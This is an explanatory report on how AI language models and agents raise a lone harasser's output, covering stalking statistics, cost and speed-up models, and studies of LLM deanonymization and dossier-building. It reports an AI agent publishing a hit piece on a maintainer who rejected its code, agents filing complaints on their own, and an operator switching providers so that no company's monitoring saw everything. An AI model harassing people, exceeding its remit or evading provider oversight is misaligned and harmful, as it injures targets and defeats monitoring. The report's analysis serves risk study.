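# How AI raises the output of a single harasser, and what limits it

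## How time used to limit a single harasser

A lone harasser is one motivated person acting against a chosen target. Long before the internet, such people wrote anonymous letters, telephoned at night and complained to employers and courts. The internet gave them a bigger audience at almost no cost, but until about 2022 they still had to look people up, compose each message and send it themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write fluent text can now do much of that work. This is the basis for the claim that time used to limit a single harasser's output and that AI lifts that limit.

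A campaign from Toronto gives an idea of what harassment by hand looked like. Nadire Atas, a former estate agent, had grudges against an old employer and the opposing lawyers in a foreclosure. Kashmir Hill (2021) reported in the New York Times that software written by a victim's relative counted more than 12,000 defamatory posts against roughly 150 people in two years. That is about sixteen a day, though some of the websites copy from one another, so the author probably typed fewer. A private investigator followed Atas to a university library one evening and watched her spend a few hours at a computer. When a judge jailed her for 74 days for contempt of court, the attacks nearly stopped, and they resumed after her release. Atas denies writing many of the posts. According to Torys' *Ontario recognizes tort of online harassment* (2021), a law firm's summary, she offered no evidence to an Ontario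 court, which concluded that most of the thousands of posts before it were defamatory and that she had published them.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python software library, rejected code that an AI program had submitted. The program then wrote and published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh argues that one bad actor could previously ruin a few lives at a time, whereas one person with a hundred such programs "can affect thousands". With such programs, the Toronto campaign would have needed only a list of names and somebody to start the software, and the posts might well have continued through the jail term. But Shambaugh was extrapolating from one program that published one article, and he could not tell at the time whether a human had ordered the attack.

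### Four kinds of harassment

Stalking has the most exact definition because governments count it. *Stalking Victimization, 2019* (Morgan and Truman, 2022), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics report, defines it as repeated unwanted contacts or behaviours that cause fear or substantial emotional distress, or would cause them in a reasonable person. The survey covered six physical behaviours, such as following someone or waiting outside a workplace, and six that use technology, such as sending unwanted messages, using tracking devices or posting personal information. To count as a stalking victim, a person must have experienced the same behaviour more than once, or two different behaviours once each. *Perceptions of Stalking* points out that a phone call or a gift may be lawful and harmless alone and still become threatening as such acts grow in duration, intensity and frequency, the last of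 which is the easiest for software to increase.

Doxxing is publishing someone's identity, address or other private details without consent. It overlaps with stalking. Among Americans stalked with technology in 2019, 29% said the offender had posted, or threatened to post, inappropriate, unwanted or personal information about them. That category is broader than doxxing and includes rumours and private photographs.

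Review bombing means posting many negative reviews to damage a business, product or person rather than to report an experience. Complaint flooding means sending an institution so many complaints, requests or claims, or such long ones, that handling them becomes a burden. Courts have long seen one version of this, in which someone brings repeated meritless cases. They can declare that person a vexatious litigant, who may then need permission to file. A judge declared Atas a vexatious litigant in 2017, after she had sued the lawyers who opposed her, then the lawyers who had represented her, then the lawyers who represented those lawyers.

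A mob can do all of this too, and so can a government. In a mob, each participant does very little, perhaps sending one message, and the harassment tends to fade when people lose interest. A state operation pays its staff and can continue as long as it has funding. A lone harasser has no other participants or paid staff. One of the Toronto targets, a historian in Nova Scotia who had never heard of Atas, told Hill it was like facing "a one-man troll farm". Stalking is also most often done by one person. Truman and Morgan (2021), in *Stalking Victimization, 2016*, found that 57% of victims had a single offender and 34% had two or more.

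### The work in a campaign

A campaign has five steps: finding information, writing, getting accounts or channels, sending, and watching what happens in order to respond. Researchers use similar breakdowns to estimate AI risks. *Small models, big threats* (2026) split past disinformation, cybersecurity, voice-cloning and deepfake cases into tasks, such as a run of posts or a chain of emails, and estimated the computing power a model would need to repeat them. The Toronto record allows a rougher estimate of this kind for human effort.

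Finding information about someone took more patience than skill. The posts about one family used photographs from LinkedIn and Facebook and named in-laws, a cousin and a teenage nephew, so somebody must have pieced together a family tree, which takes hours but no money. Among victims of physical stalking in 2019, 42% said the offender had pestered their friends or family about their whereabouts. Working out who was behind an anonymous account was harder, and few people had the skill or patience for it.

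The time a harasser spent writing depended on the kind of text. Insults take seconds, and the Toronto posts repeated a handful of accusations. But at the start of this decade, a complaint or a planning objection took research, form-filling and often specialist knowledge, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*, a Ukrainian article on British public bodies. Someone without that knowledge could pay a lawyer or give up.

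Channels for harassment were easy to find, partly because complaint sites let people post anonymously and did no fact-checking. These sites often charged victims to remove posts, and one of them, Ripoff Report, offered an "arbitration" service for up to $2,000. Other channels took some ingenuity. In 2009 somebody answered sex advertisements in the name of a junior lawyer on the foreclosure case, and metadata from the emails pointed to Atas. Posing as many people took more work, since each false account needed an email address, sometimes a phone number, and enough history to look real.

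Sending many messages took hours at a keyboard for anyone who could not program. It took little time for anyone who could, because a short script will post the same text thousands of times. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found two spam campaigns on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, that produced 7,179 hostile or manipulative posts on a single day in January 2026, probably under one operator. That is more than half of the two-year Toronto count. The campaigns had no chosen victim, and they used a kind of scripted posting that predates modern AI. Before 2022, bulk senders' messages lacked variety, which made them easy to detect because filters and human readers quickly spot repeated text.

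Watching and responding was the step that kept the harasser occupied, and it was risky. After Ripoff Report removed 14 posts in December 2016, Atas phoned its founder to protest. He recorded his calls, and the recordings became evidence that she was behind the abuse. When a judge told her to stop posting about the lawyers, she began writing about their relatives. A week after she lost her temper in an interview with Hill, someone started posting about Hill too, and within another week there were more than 100 posts, which Atas denied writing.

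Money plays little part in this. The law firm Foglers notes in its account of the case that Atas was insolvent by the time of the 2021 judgment.

### Language models, agents and open-weight models

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes and answers in ordinary language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some requests. ChatGPT brought LLMs to the general public in November 2022, so that year is a sensible dividing line. In late 2026, anyone with a browser can use one for free. Сизов describes people producing letters in minutes that take officials far longer to read and answer. An LLM does the writing for a harasser, including any specialist vocabulary.

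An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools such as a browser or email, able to carry out several steps without a person approving each one. Agents can therefore carry out the other four steps. They used to be a hobbyist's tool and are now a consumer product. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a user of Muse, Meta's agent, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina. By his own account, the agent set up emails to members of Congress and filed a whole lawsuit against Meta by itself. The complaints also went to federal regulators and the president's office, according to Raw Story's *Trump ally in court after his rogue AI's complaint campaign* (2026). He was pursuing a grievance against a company, which is not harassment, but a complaint flooder would need the same steps. Hobbyists have more freedom. The person behind the program that attacked Shambaugh came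 forward anonymously and said it was an agent built on software called OpenClaw, with its own accounts, running on an isolated virtual computer. According to Shambaugh, the operator switched between several companies' models so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, and run the model outside the developer's control. A company that offers a model as an online service can log requests, block some of them and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when someone else runs a downloaded copy. In late 2026, an ordinary laptop can run a small open-weight model that writes fluent short messages, while the largest ones need expensive hardware or a rented server. Even a small model could easily write a few thousand abusive posts.

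### How long stalkers went on before AI

Stalking is the one kind of harassment with good national figures from before 2022. The Bureau of Justice Statistics asked American victims how long the stalking had lasted and how many times the unwanted behaviour had happened.

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | | |
| Less than 1 month | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| 1 month to under 1 year | 45.3% | 43.7% |
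| 1 year to under 2 years | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 years or more | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| **Number of times** | | |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 58.1% |
| 11 to 50 | 18.7% | 19.2% |
| More than 50 | 7.9% | 7.2% |
| Too many to count | 9.4% | 10.8% |

The results for the two years are close. An earlier round in 2006 used different questions, so its results are not comparable. In *Stalking Victimization in the United States*, Baum, Catalano and colleagues (2009) found that 46% of victims in that round had at least one unwanted contact a week and that 11% had been stalked for five years or more.

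Police files and clinical studies describe more persistent people. In *Characteristics of the stalking campaign*, Acquadro Maran, Varetto and colleagues (2020) examined 271 Italian police files from 2009 to 2018. The stalking had lasted 96 weeks on average before the victim reported it, but a few extreme cases raise that average, since durations ranged from one week to about twenty years. Women were typically contacted at least daily, men about weekly. The same paper cites earlier research by the forensic mental health specialists Purcell, Pathé and Mullen, who found median durations of 12 months for male stalkers and 22 months for female ones. *The Impact of Stalking and Its Predictors* found that about half of its 258 victims had been stalked for a year or less. Stalkers' own reports are similar. Among the young adults in *Who Are the Stalkers in Hong Kong?*, 42% of those who had stalked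 someone did so once to several times a day, and the most common duration was two to twelve months.

National surveys are a better guide to the ordinary case, since people who go to the police have usually been through worse. Most American victims counted ten incidents or fewer. Anybody can send ten messages in an evening, so a shortage of time cannot explain why most of these stalkers stopped there. If time was a binding limit, it applied to the minority at the bottom of the table, where the survey gives almost no detail, since "too many to count" could mean sixty messages or six thousand. The surveys also count victims rather than offenders, so they would not show that 150 victims had the same harasser.

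### Time, skill, stamina and fear

Four things can limit a harasser, and arguments about AI often fail to distinguish them. Time is the hours the work takes. Skill is knowing how to find an address, word a legal claim or manage false accounts. Emotional stamina is the ability to stay angry or obsessed long enough to keep going. Fear of being caught includes fear of arrest, lawsuits and exposure to friends and employers.

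AI reduces the first two. An LLM drafts the complaint and supplies the legal phrasing, and an agent can do the searching and sending.

The role of stamina is less clear. The law firm Lerners quotes the Toronto judge, who inferred serious mental illness from the persistence of the campaign and asked what mentally sound person "would devote so much time and energy" to it. Most people's anger runs out sooner. An AI agent could keep the harassment going after that, because someone who starts it on a bad evening has to act to stop it, whereas previously doing nothing was enough. But this only helps a harasser who is content to delegate. In the 2006 survey, 37% of victims attributed the stalking to retaliation, anger or spite, and 33% to a wish for control (they could give more than one reason). A harasser acting out of spite may be content to delegate, but a man who wants his former wife to know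 that he is watching her gets much less out of it.

Fear seems to stop some people. American victims whose stalking had ended most often credited a police warning (15.6%), and Acquadro Maran and colleagues cite Italian figures in which stalking ceased after a formal police warning in 59.8% of cases. Some of those stalkers would have stopped anyway, so the true effect is smaller. Shambaugh's view that agents remove this restraint because nobody can trace them is too strong as a general rule. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which considers cases such as sustained harassment of a former partner, describes planting identifiable content where an agent will pick it up, so that an authority can trace the agent to its owner. Also, 67% of American stalking victims in 2019 knew their stalker, and an ex-husband is still the first suspect even if an agent wrote the message. Anonymity helps a stalker most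 when all contact is remote. Among victims of technology-only stalking, 26% could not say what relationship, if any, they had with the offender.

Some harassers have little fear of legal penalties. Atas had no money for a court to take, and jail interrupted her for 74 days. The main limit on a harasser like her was the number of hours she could spend at a keyboard.

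## How much faster AI makes a campaign

If a harasser already spends every spare hour on a campaign, how much AI speeds it up depends on how much of that time goes to work AI can do. An LLM may research and write in seconds, but the harasser still spends minutes logging in, filling in forms and pressing send. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967 to describe how much faster a computer can get when only part of its work speeds up.

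Call the original time per item 1, and suppose AI does a share p of the work k times faster. The item now takes (1 − p) + p/k, so in the same hours the harasser's output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − p), which it never exceeds.

In an illustrative case with invented figures, an item takes 17 minutes to research and write and 3 minutes to send, so p is 0.85. If AI does the research and writing thirty times faster, that part takes 34 seconds and the whole item takes just over three and a half minutes. The harasser can then produce about 5.6 times as many items. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, sending would still take 3 minutes, which limits the increase to about 6.7 times. In a three-hour evening, the harasser goes from 9 items to about 50, and could not exceed 60 however fast the AI was.

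The closest evidence on whether a thirtyfold speed-up is realistic comes from spear phishing, in which a fraudster emails a named person using details about them. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) put the work of targeting 112 people at 590 minutes by hand and a projected 15 minutes if software did both the research and the writing, a 39-fold speed-up. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated time savings from 100,000 conversations with Claude. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, work that would take a person 90 minutes went roughly 80% faster, which is about a fivefold speed-up if it means an 80% cut in time. In the 20-minute example, a fivefold speed-up gives 3.1 times the output and a 39-fold one gives 5.8 times, so a speed-up about eight times as large less than doubles the output.

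The split between writing and sending matters more, as three invented items show:

| Item | Research and writing | Sending | Output if writing is 30 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Personalised message | 17 minutes | 3 minutes | 5.6 times | 6.7 times |
| Formal complaint | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 19 times | 49 times |

While a person still has to press send, then, an LLM does far more for a complaint flooder than for somebody who sends abuse.

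### When software also does the sending

An agent can log in, fill in the form and submit it, which removes the 3 minutes and the ceiling with them. The harasser spends some time setting it up and then none on each item. Output is then the smallest of what labour, accounts and platform caps allow:

items per day = min(hours available ÷ hours per item, accounts × daily cap per account)

Suppose a harasser has three hours and four accounts, and the platform lets each account post 20 times a day. Labour limits the harasser to 9 items by hand or 50 with an LLM. An agent removes that limit, but the four accounts can post only 80 items, so automating the sending adds about 60% to the output with an LLM. After that, a faster model would add nothing, but four more accounts would double the output. Accounts probably become the limit outside this example too. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative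 Language Models and Influence Operations*, notes that propagandists often spend more on maintaining false accounts than on producing content.

Reading each item before it goes out limits a harasser's output again. The Decoder reports that a later Anthropic study found bigger time savings on complex tasks, but also that Claude fails at them more often. Suppose half the drafts in the 20-minute example are useless. If software could discard the bad ones, output would still be 4.8 times the original. If the harasser has to spend a minute reading each draft, output would be only 3.3 times the original, because the reading now takes longer than the writing. A harasser who doesn't care whether an accusation is accurate can skip the reading, which may be one of the few real advantages a harasser has over an honest user of the same software.

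### Minutes to send, hours to handle

The handling burden is the time that staff or a victim need to read, check and answer what arrives. Suppose each item in the example takes the recipient 30 minutes:

| Method | Sender's time | Items | Handling time | Recipient's hours per sender's hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3 hours | 9 | 4.5 hours | 1.5 |
| LLM writes, person sends | 3 hours | 50 | 25 hours | about 8 |
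| Agent writes and sends | 1 hour of setup | 80 | 40 hours | 40 |

In the last row, one hour of a harasser's time takes up a full working week of an official's time. If the agent repeats the run the next day without further attention from the harasser, the ratio of the official's time to the harasser's doubles.

The table holds handling time constant, which understates the work for recipients. An LLM can make a complaint longer with almost no extra effort from the sender, and the recipient has to read the extra pages. Errors also burden the recipient more than the sender. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that if 10% of an attacker's attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. An official who receives the same output has to check all of it to find the invented tenth. Recipients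 can also use LLMs to sort and summarise complaints, which would bring the ratio down. But a public body that owes the complainant an answer usually can't delete a complaint unread, as a person can with spam.

### Musser's cost model and 2026 prices

Musser's paper makes the same comparison in dollars. It concerns state propaganda and uses 2023 prices, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but the structure of its model is still sound.

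Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from Russian job advertisements and press reports. Dividing wages by output gives an average cost of $0.44 a post. LLM companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and Musser allowed 40 tokens for a post. At 2023 prices, a post cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024 to generate. Full automation was therefore always cheaper per post, and the savings covered each dollar of setup costs after about 2.3 posts.

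In 2023, though, Musser expected most operators to keep a person reviewing the drafts. That arrangement is cheaper than writing by hand when

(w/(αL) + IC) / u < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC is the price of generating one draft, and u is the share of drafts that are usable. Because IC is small, the condition is roughly α > 1/u. If reviewing is four times faster than writing, about one draft in four has to be usable. Musser ran the cost model with 10,000 sets of plausible values and found an average break-even point of 25% usable drafts, with most results between 12% and 51%. A highly reliable language model cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

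Prices have since fallen sharply, but only for small models. OpenAI's *Pricing* from September 2026 still lists GPT-4 at $60 per million tokens of output, the price Musser used. OpenAI charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra, at the top of its range, and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model of that generation. Anthropic's *Pricing* from November 2026 also lists its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.50. In July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its previous small model by about 80% but had not changed the price of its most powerful version.

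The table shows the cost, at these prices, of Musser's 40-token post and of 12,000 such posts, about the number in the Toronto campaign. It includes only the cost of the text that the model writes.

| Writer | One post | 12,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person, Musser's average | $0.44 | $5,280 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.0024 | $28.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | $0.0020 | $24.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | $0.0016 | $19.20 |
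| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 | $0.00002 | $0.24 |

The price of two years of defamation has fallen from $28.80 to 24 cents, but $28.80 was hardly an obstacle. The fall changes little even in Musser's model. At the midpoints of the ranges, with 75% of drafts usable, a reviewed post cost about 9.4 cents in 2023 and costs 8.1 cents at the cheapest 2026 price. Nearly all of that is the reviewer's wage. Skipping review saves much more, and Musser thought this could already work in 2023 for campaigns meant only to distract, where the quality of each post doesn't matter. A lone harasser pays no wages, so for them the saving is in hours of work.

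Musser also looked at whether AI companies could make misuse expensive by detecting it and closing accounts. If a company caught one output in ten, propagandists would spend less writing by hand. But if they could switch to an open-weight model that performed 90% as well, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or about 2.5 cents each.

Longer, personalised text costs more than a short post but still very little. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put 1,000 personalised emails at $10 and under two hours. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives $0.002 to $0.004 an email, using prices 60 to 100 times those of the cheapest current models. Web searches are now expensive by comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000, so one search costs as much as 500 short posts. An agent costs more because it works through many steps. Anthropic's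 worked example of a one-hour coding session costs $0.58, well below any minimum wage in a rich country.

### Herley's scalable and non-scalable attacks

Costs like these undermine the distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks, which security researchers have relied on since 2010. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asked why so few internet users are harmed when so many neglect basic precautions. The answer depended on how an attack's cost, C, grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs less than twice as much: C(2N) < 2C(N). A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so C(2N) = 2C(N).

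Herley compared mass and targeted attacks using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spent the same amount on an hour of minimum-wage work per target would reach 386 people. In an experiment that Herley cites, personal details raised the success rate of fraud from 16% to 72%, but a spammer could afford them only if they added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names, which may open the occasional bank account but would cost far more to find for a million people than they are worth. Spammers therefore sent everyone the same text, and attackers who did research targeted the rich. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) still classed spear phishing as non-scalable because it uses information about the target.

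A 40-token post on the cheapest models of 2026 also costs $0.00002. Researching each target still costs well above Herley's threshold, so whether a personalised campaign scales now depends on its size. Suppose a harasser spends an hour on setup, valued at the US minimum wage of $7.25, and the software then does one web search, reads one page and writes one message for each target, for just over one cent per person. Reaching 150 people, as many as the Toronto campaign targeted, costs $8.80. Reaching 300 costs $10.36, only 18% more, so the attack is scalable by Herley's definition. For the spammer with 350 million addresses, the same method would cost $3.6 million and bring in a few thousand dollars.

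Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to have to choose between depth and breadth, and that LLMs will let them have both. In one of their tests, an LLM went through half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and, without human help, found that an executive was having an affair with another employee. As of May 2025, before the latest price cuts, searching the same emails just for passwords and card numbers cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable LLMs, compared with $1.50 with conventional software, and they acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

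*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested whether personalised text loses quality when no person is involved, by sending phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The groups had only about 25 people each, and the comparison was unequal because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the software wrote a separate one for each person. That difference is realistic, though, since experts can write fewer individual emails in an hour. Clicks are also a poor measure of fear, so the result mainly suggests that the text was believable.

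All of this work on costs assumes attackers who want money, and Herley's 2016 paper leaves open who is most at risk from those who don't. Most people are safe from targeted fraud because they aren't worth the trouble, but a former partner was always worth the trouble to a stalker, however many hours it took. Because AI makes it quick to personalise messages, it changes less for the former partner than for the people around them. A harasser can now send a different, well-informed message to each of the victim's colleagues and relatives, who might once have been spared because there were too many of them.

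### More output and more harm

Harm may not rise in proportion to the number of items counted above. A victim's hundredth abusive message in a day probably adds less distress than the first. If distress grew with the square root of the number of messages (an assumption made only for illustration), 5.6 times as many messages would cause about 2.4 times the distress. The nearest evidence comes from fraud, where Herley argued in 2010 that mass phishing lowers the value of each stolen password because thieves collect more than they can use. The analogy to harassment is weak because a victim's fear isn't traded in a market.

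For institutions, the harm can instead grow faster than the number of complaints. An office that can clear 100 complaints a week and normally receives 90 can absorb the 9 that a harasser writes by hand. If the harasser uses AI to send 50 a week, the office falls another 40 behind each week. Complaint flooding also had the largest gain in the Amdahl calculation, so AI's effect should be easier to see there than in the other three kinds of harassment.

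A victim who has blocked every channel receives nothing, however much the harasser produces. But blocking stops only what is addressed to the victim, not posts that strangers read or letters to an employer, and a harasser with a new account can get through until the victim blocks that one too. In the formula for daily output, a blocked account counts as zero accounts, even with a faster model.

The calculation also assumes that the harasser wants to send more and lacks only the time. The surveys of American victims suggest that this is untrue of most stalkers, some of whom may use AI to send the same few messages with less effort. Musser raises a similar doubt about propagandists, who may stop looking for savings once their methods work well enough. Deepfaked video stayed a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and AI-generated images became common in disinformation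 only once the tools were easy to use. Ease of use may therefore matter more than price or capability.

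## Identifying and exposing people

A harasser with a grudge against a colleague already knows who the target is, but one with a grudge against an anonymous reviewer or a stranger on a forum first has to find out. Identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account, one run under an invented name, is called deanonymization.

### Why pseudonyms used to work

Pseudonymous accounts were rarely strictly anonymous. Someone who mentions a city, a profession, an old university and a rare hobby over five years has probably revealed enough for a patient reader to identify them. Researchers have known this about structured data for decades. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender could single out 87% of Americans. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched public profiles on the film site IMDb to ratings that Netflix had released without names.

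Their method needed data already sorted into columns, such as film, rating and date. A forum history is prose, so a person had to read it, interpret the clues and check candidates one by one. That took hours, and hardly anybody was worth that much time. US lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) find the same idea in a 2014 European ruling that made Google delist an old newspaper notice about a man's debt, even though the notice was public. Paleka said in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that for anyone relying on nobody spending hours or days on an investigation, "this security model is now broken".

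### The Hacker News test

Paleka was speaking about an earlier study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Scoring a deanonymization method requires the right answers, which nobody has for truly anonymous accounts, and unmasking their owners would have been unethical. The researchers therefore used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles, personal websites and other direct identifiers, but left in interests, demographics and institutions. An agent with web search then tried to name the person from the summary.

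The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. It correctly identified 67% of the people who could be found (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each profile cost $1 to $4.

Two smaller tests on Reddit went less well. Among 25 academics, the agent found 13 and named the wrong person for 5. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named the wrong person for one and found only 9, probably because many of them discussed software jobs in general terms.

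Only one test involved people whom somebody had seriously tried to anonymise. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. The researchers checked its matches by hand and judged 9 correct and 2 wrong, but they can't be certain. Scientists are also easy to identify because they publish papers about the projects they discuss in interviews.

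### Extraction, search, reasoning and calibration

An agent that browses the web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of the work the search engine did, so Lermen and colleagues also built a method that looks for matches within a fixed set of profiles. In the extraction step, an LLM turns someone's posts into a short list of facts about them. The search step converts each list into numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the closest candidates. In the reasoning step, an LLM compares those candidates with the target and chooses one or none. The calibration step gives each match a confidence score, so an attacker who wants fewer mistakes can discard the doubtful ones.

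They tried this on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A stalker would work in the same direction, from a known person to an account that person may think is private. The older method in the table is adapted from the Netflix attack.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
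| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision comes from the reasoning step, which used to need a human investigator. Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and a rough extrapolation gives 45% with a million.

For two further datasets, Lermen and colleagues split individual Reddit users' histories in half and tested whether the method could match the halves. With a gap of a year between the halves, it matched about a third of users at 99% precision. With only opinions about films to go on, it matched 2.8% of 9,781 users at the same precision. Users who had written more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users with one film in common between the two halves and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The researchers' summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduced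 in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, mentions inferring where someone lives from "a handful of comments". That may be possible when the comments are revealing, but people who post little about themselves still seem fairly safe.

Other groups have found similar abilities. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the Netflix data and found that agents identified 79.2% of people in the version with the least information, compared with 56.0% for a conventional method. The gap is much narrower than on Hacker News, presumably because film ratings are already structured as a table. Agents also sometimes linked a person to an identity when nobody had asked them to. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, matched anonymised reviews by the same author among tens of thousands of texts, a technique that could also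 link a harasser's own accounts.

The flyingpenguin blog post *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy* objects that the Hacker News test defeats only casual pseudonymity. Lermen and colleagues largely concede the point, describing their edited profiles as "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". The 67% figure is therefore too high for the average account and far too high for a careful whistleblower. But most people have only casual pseudonymity, including someone who leaves a bad review of a local builder. Software that rewrites posts to hide clues might help them, although *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations had tested such defences only against models without web search.

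### How often the wrong person gets named

The agent could, in principle, identify everyone in the Hacker News test. Many real targets can't be identified, because they have said too little or because nothing online connects the clues to a name, so any name the agent gives for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower outside their test, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about an average profile.

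This illustrative calculation uses that assumption. The agent finds 67% of findable people and gives a wrong name in 25 of every 338 attempts (7.4%), whether or not the target is findable. The shares of findable targets are invented.

| Findable targets | Right names per 1,000 attempts | Wrong names per 1,000 attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 669 | 74 | 90% |
| Half | 334 | 74 | 82% |
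| One in ten | 67 | 74 | 47% |
| One in a hundred | 7 | 74 | 8% |

If one target in ten can be found, a name from the agent is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even if the agent performs as well as it did in the test. At $1 to $4 an attempt, each correct name then costs about $15 to $60, much less than paying an investigator for hours of work.

The 7.4% is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from people for whom a correct match existed. When there is none, an agent might abstain more often because nothing fits, or it might pick the nearest lookalike. An attacker can also keep only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their fixed-set method could still find 9% of findable people at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 were findable. That estimate deserves little weight because, at those rates, 90% precision allows about one false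 match per million unfindable targets, and the experiment included only 5,000 such targets.

A lone harasser won't make 1,000 attempts, but 1,000 harassers with a grudge might make one each. Each would get one name or none, and nothing in the answer would show whether it was one of the 67 or one of the 74. Checking the name against the clues doesn't help much, because the agent chose even the wrong person for fitting them. That person may well have the right job in the right city. Someone wrongly accused has never seen the posts and can't easily prove they didn't write them. The harasser would also expect the real author to deny it. An honest investigator would look for evidence outside the profile before acting, but an angry person with a plausible name may see no need to.

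### Dossiers on people whose names are known

Once a harasser has a target's name, an agent can collect more information about that person. Paleka and colleagues built an agent that writes dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources anyone can query online. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the agent produced dossiers on about 140 people, averaging 12,800 words and costing about $100 each. The volunteers' median estimate was that a human would need 30 hours to produce the same result. At $72 an hour, the average rate charged by the investigators in the study, that work would cost $2,160.

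The study also compared the agent with three professional investigators on 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. In about four hours, the professionals answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70. SecurityLab's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), a Russian report, points out that the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, which they would normally do, so the 18-fold saving applies to desk research. Seven people is also a very small sample.

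The agent inferred some of its findings rather than looking them up. It worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. He believed the address wasn't recorded anywhere online. The agent also found evidence of an affair in two overlapping relationship timelines. A stalker or a vengeful former partner could use either finding.

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. 爱范儿 reports that the dossier described these details as deliberate mild obfuscation. Only the girlfriend decoy had any effect, adding 5% to the cost.

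About 97% of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full found at least one mistake. SecurityLab reports that a detailed check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of statements to be false, and readers judged 13% of the false statements capable of serious harm. One dossier contained a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated professional achievements. Another listed the family cat, which had a Facebook page, as the volunteer's sister. A harasser who published the first dossier would defame the volunteer, possibly without knowing it, and the thousands of accurate words around the accusation would make it more believable.

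### Photographs and faces

Vision-language models, which are LLMs that also accept images, can use buildings, road markings, plants and similar details to estimate where someone took a photograph, even without any text. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025). Accuracy reached 61% on pictures resembling those on social media, but the models did poorly on generic street scenes. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better result for street scenes, with the best models placing up to 49% within a kilometre of the true location. The two tests used different images and models, and newer models are probably better than those in either test.

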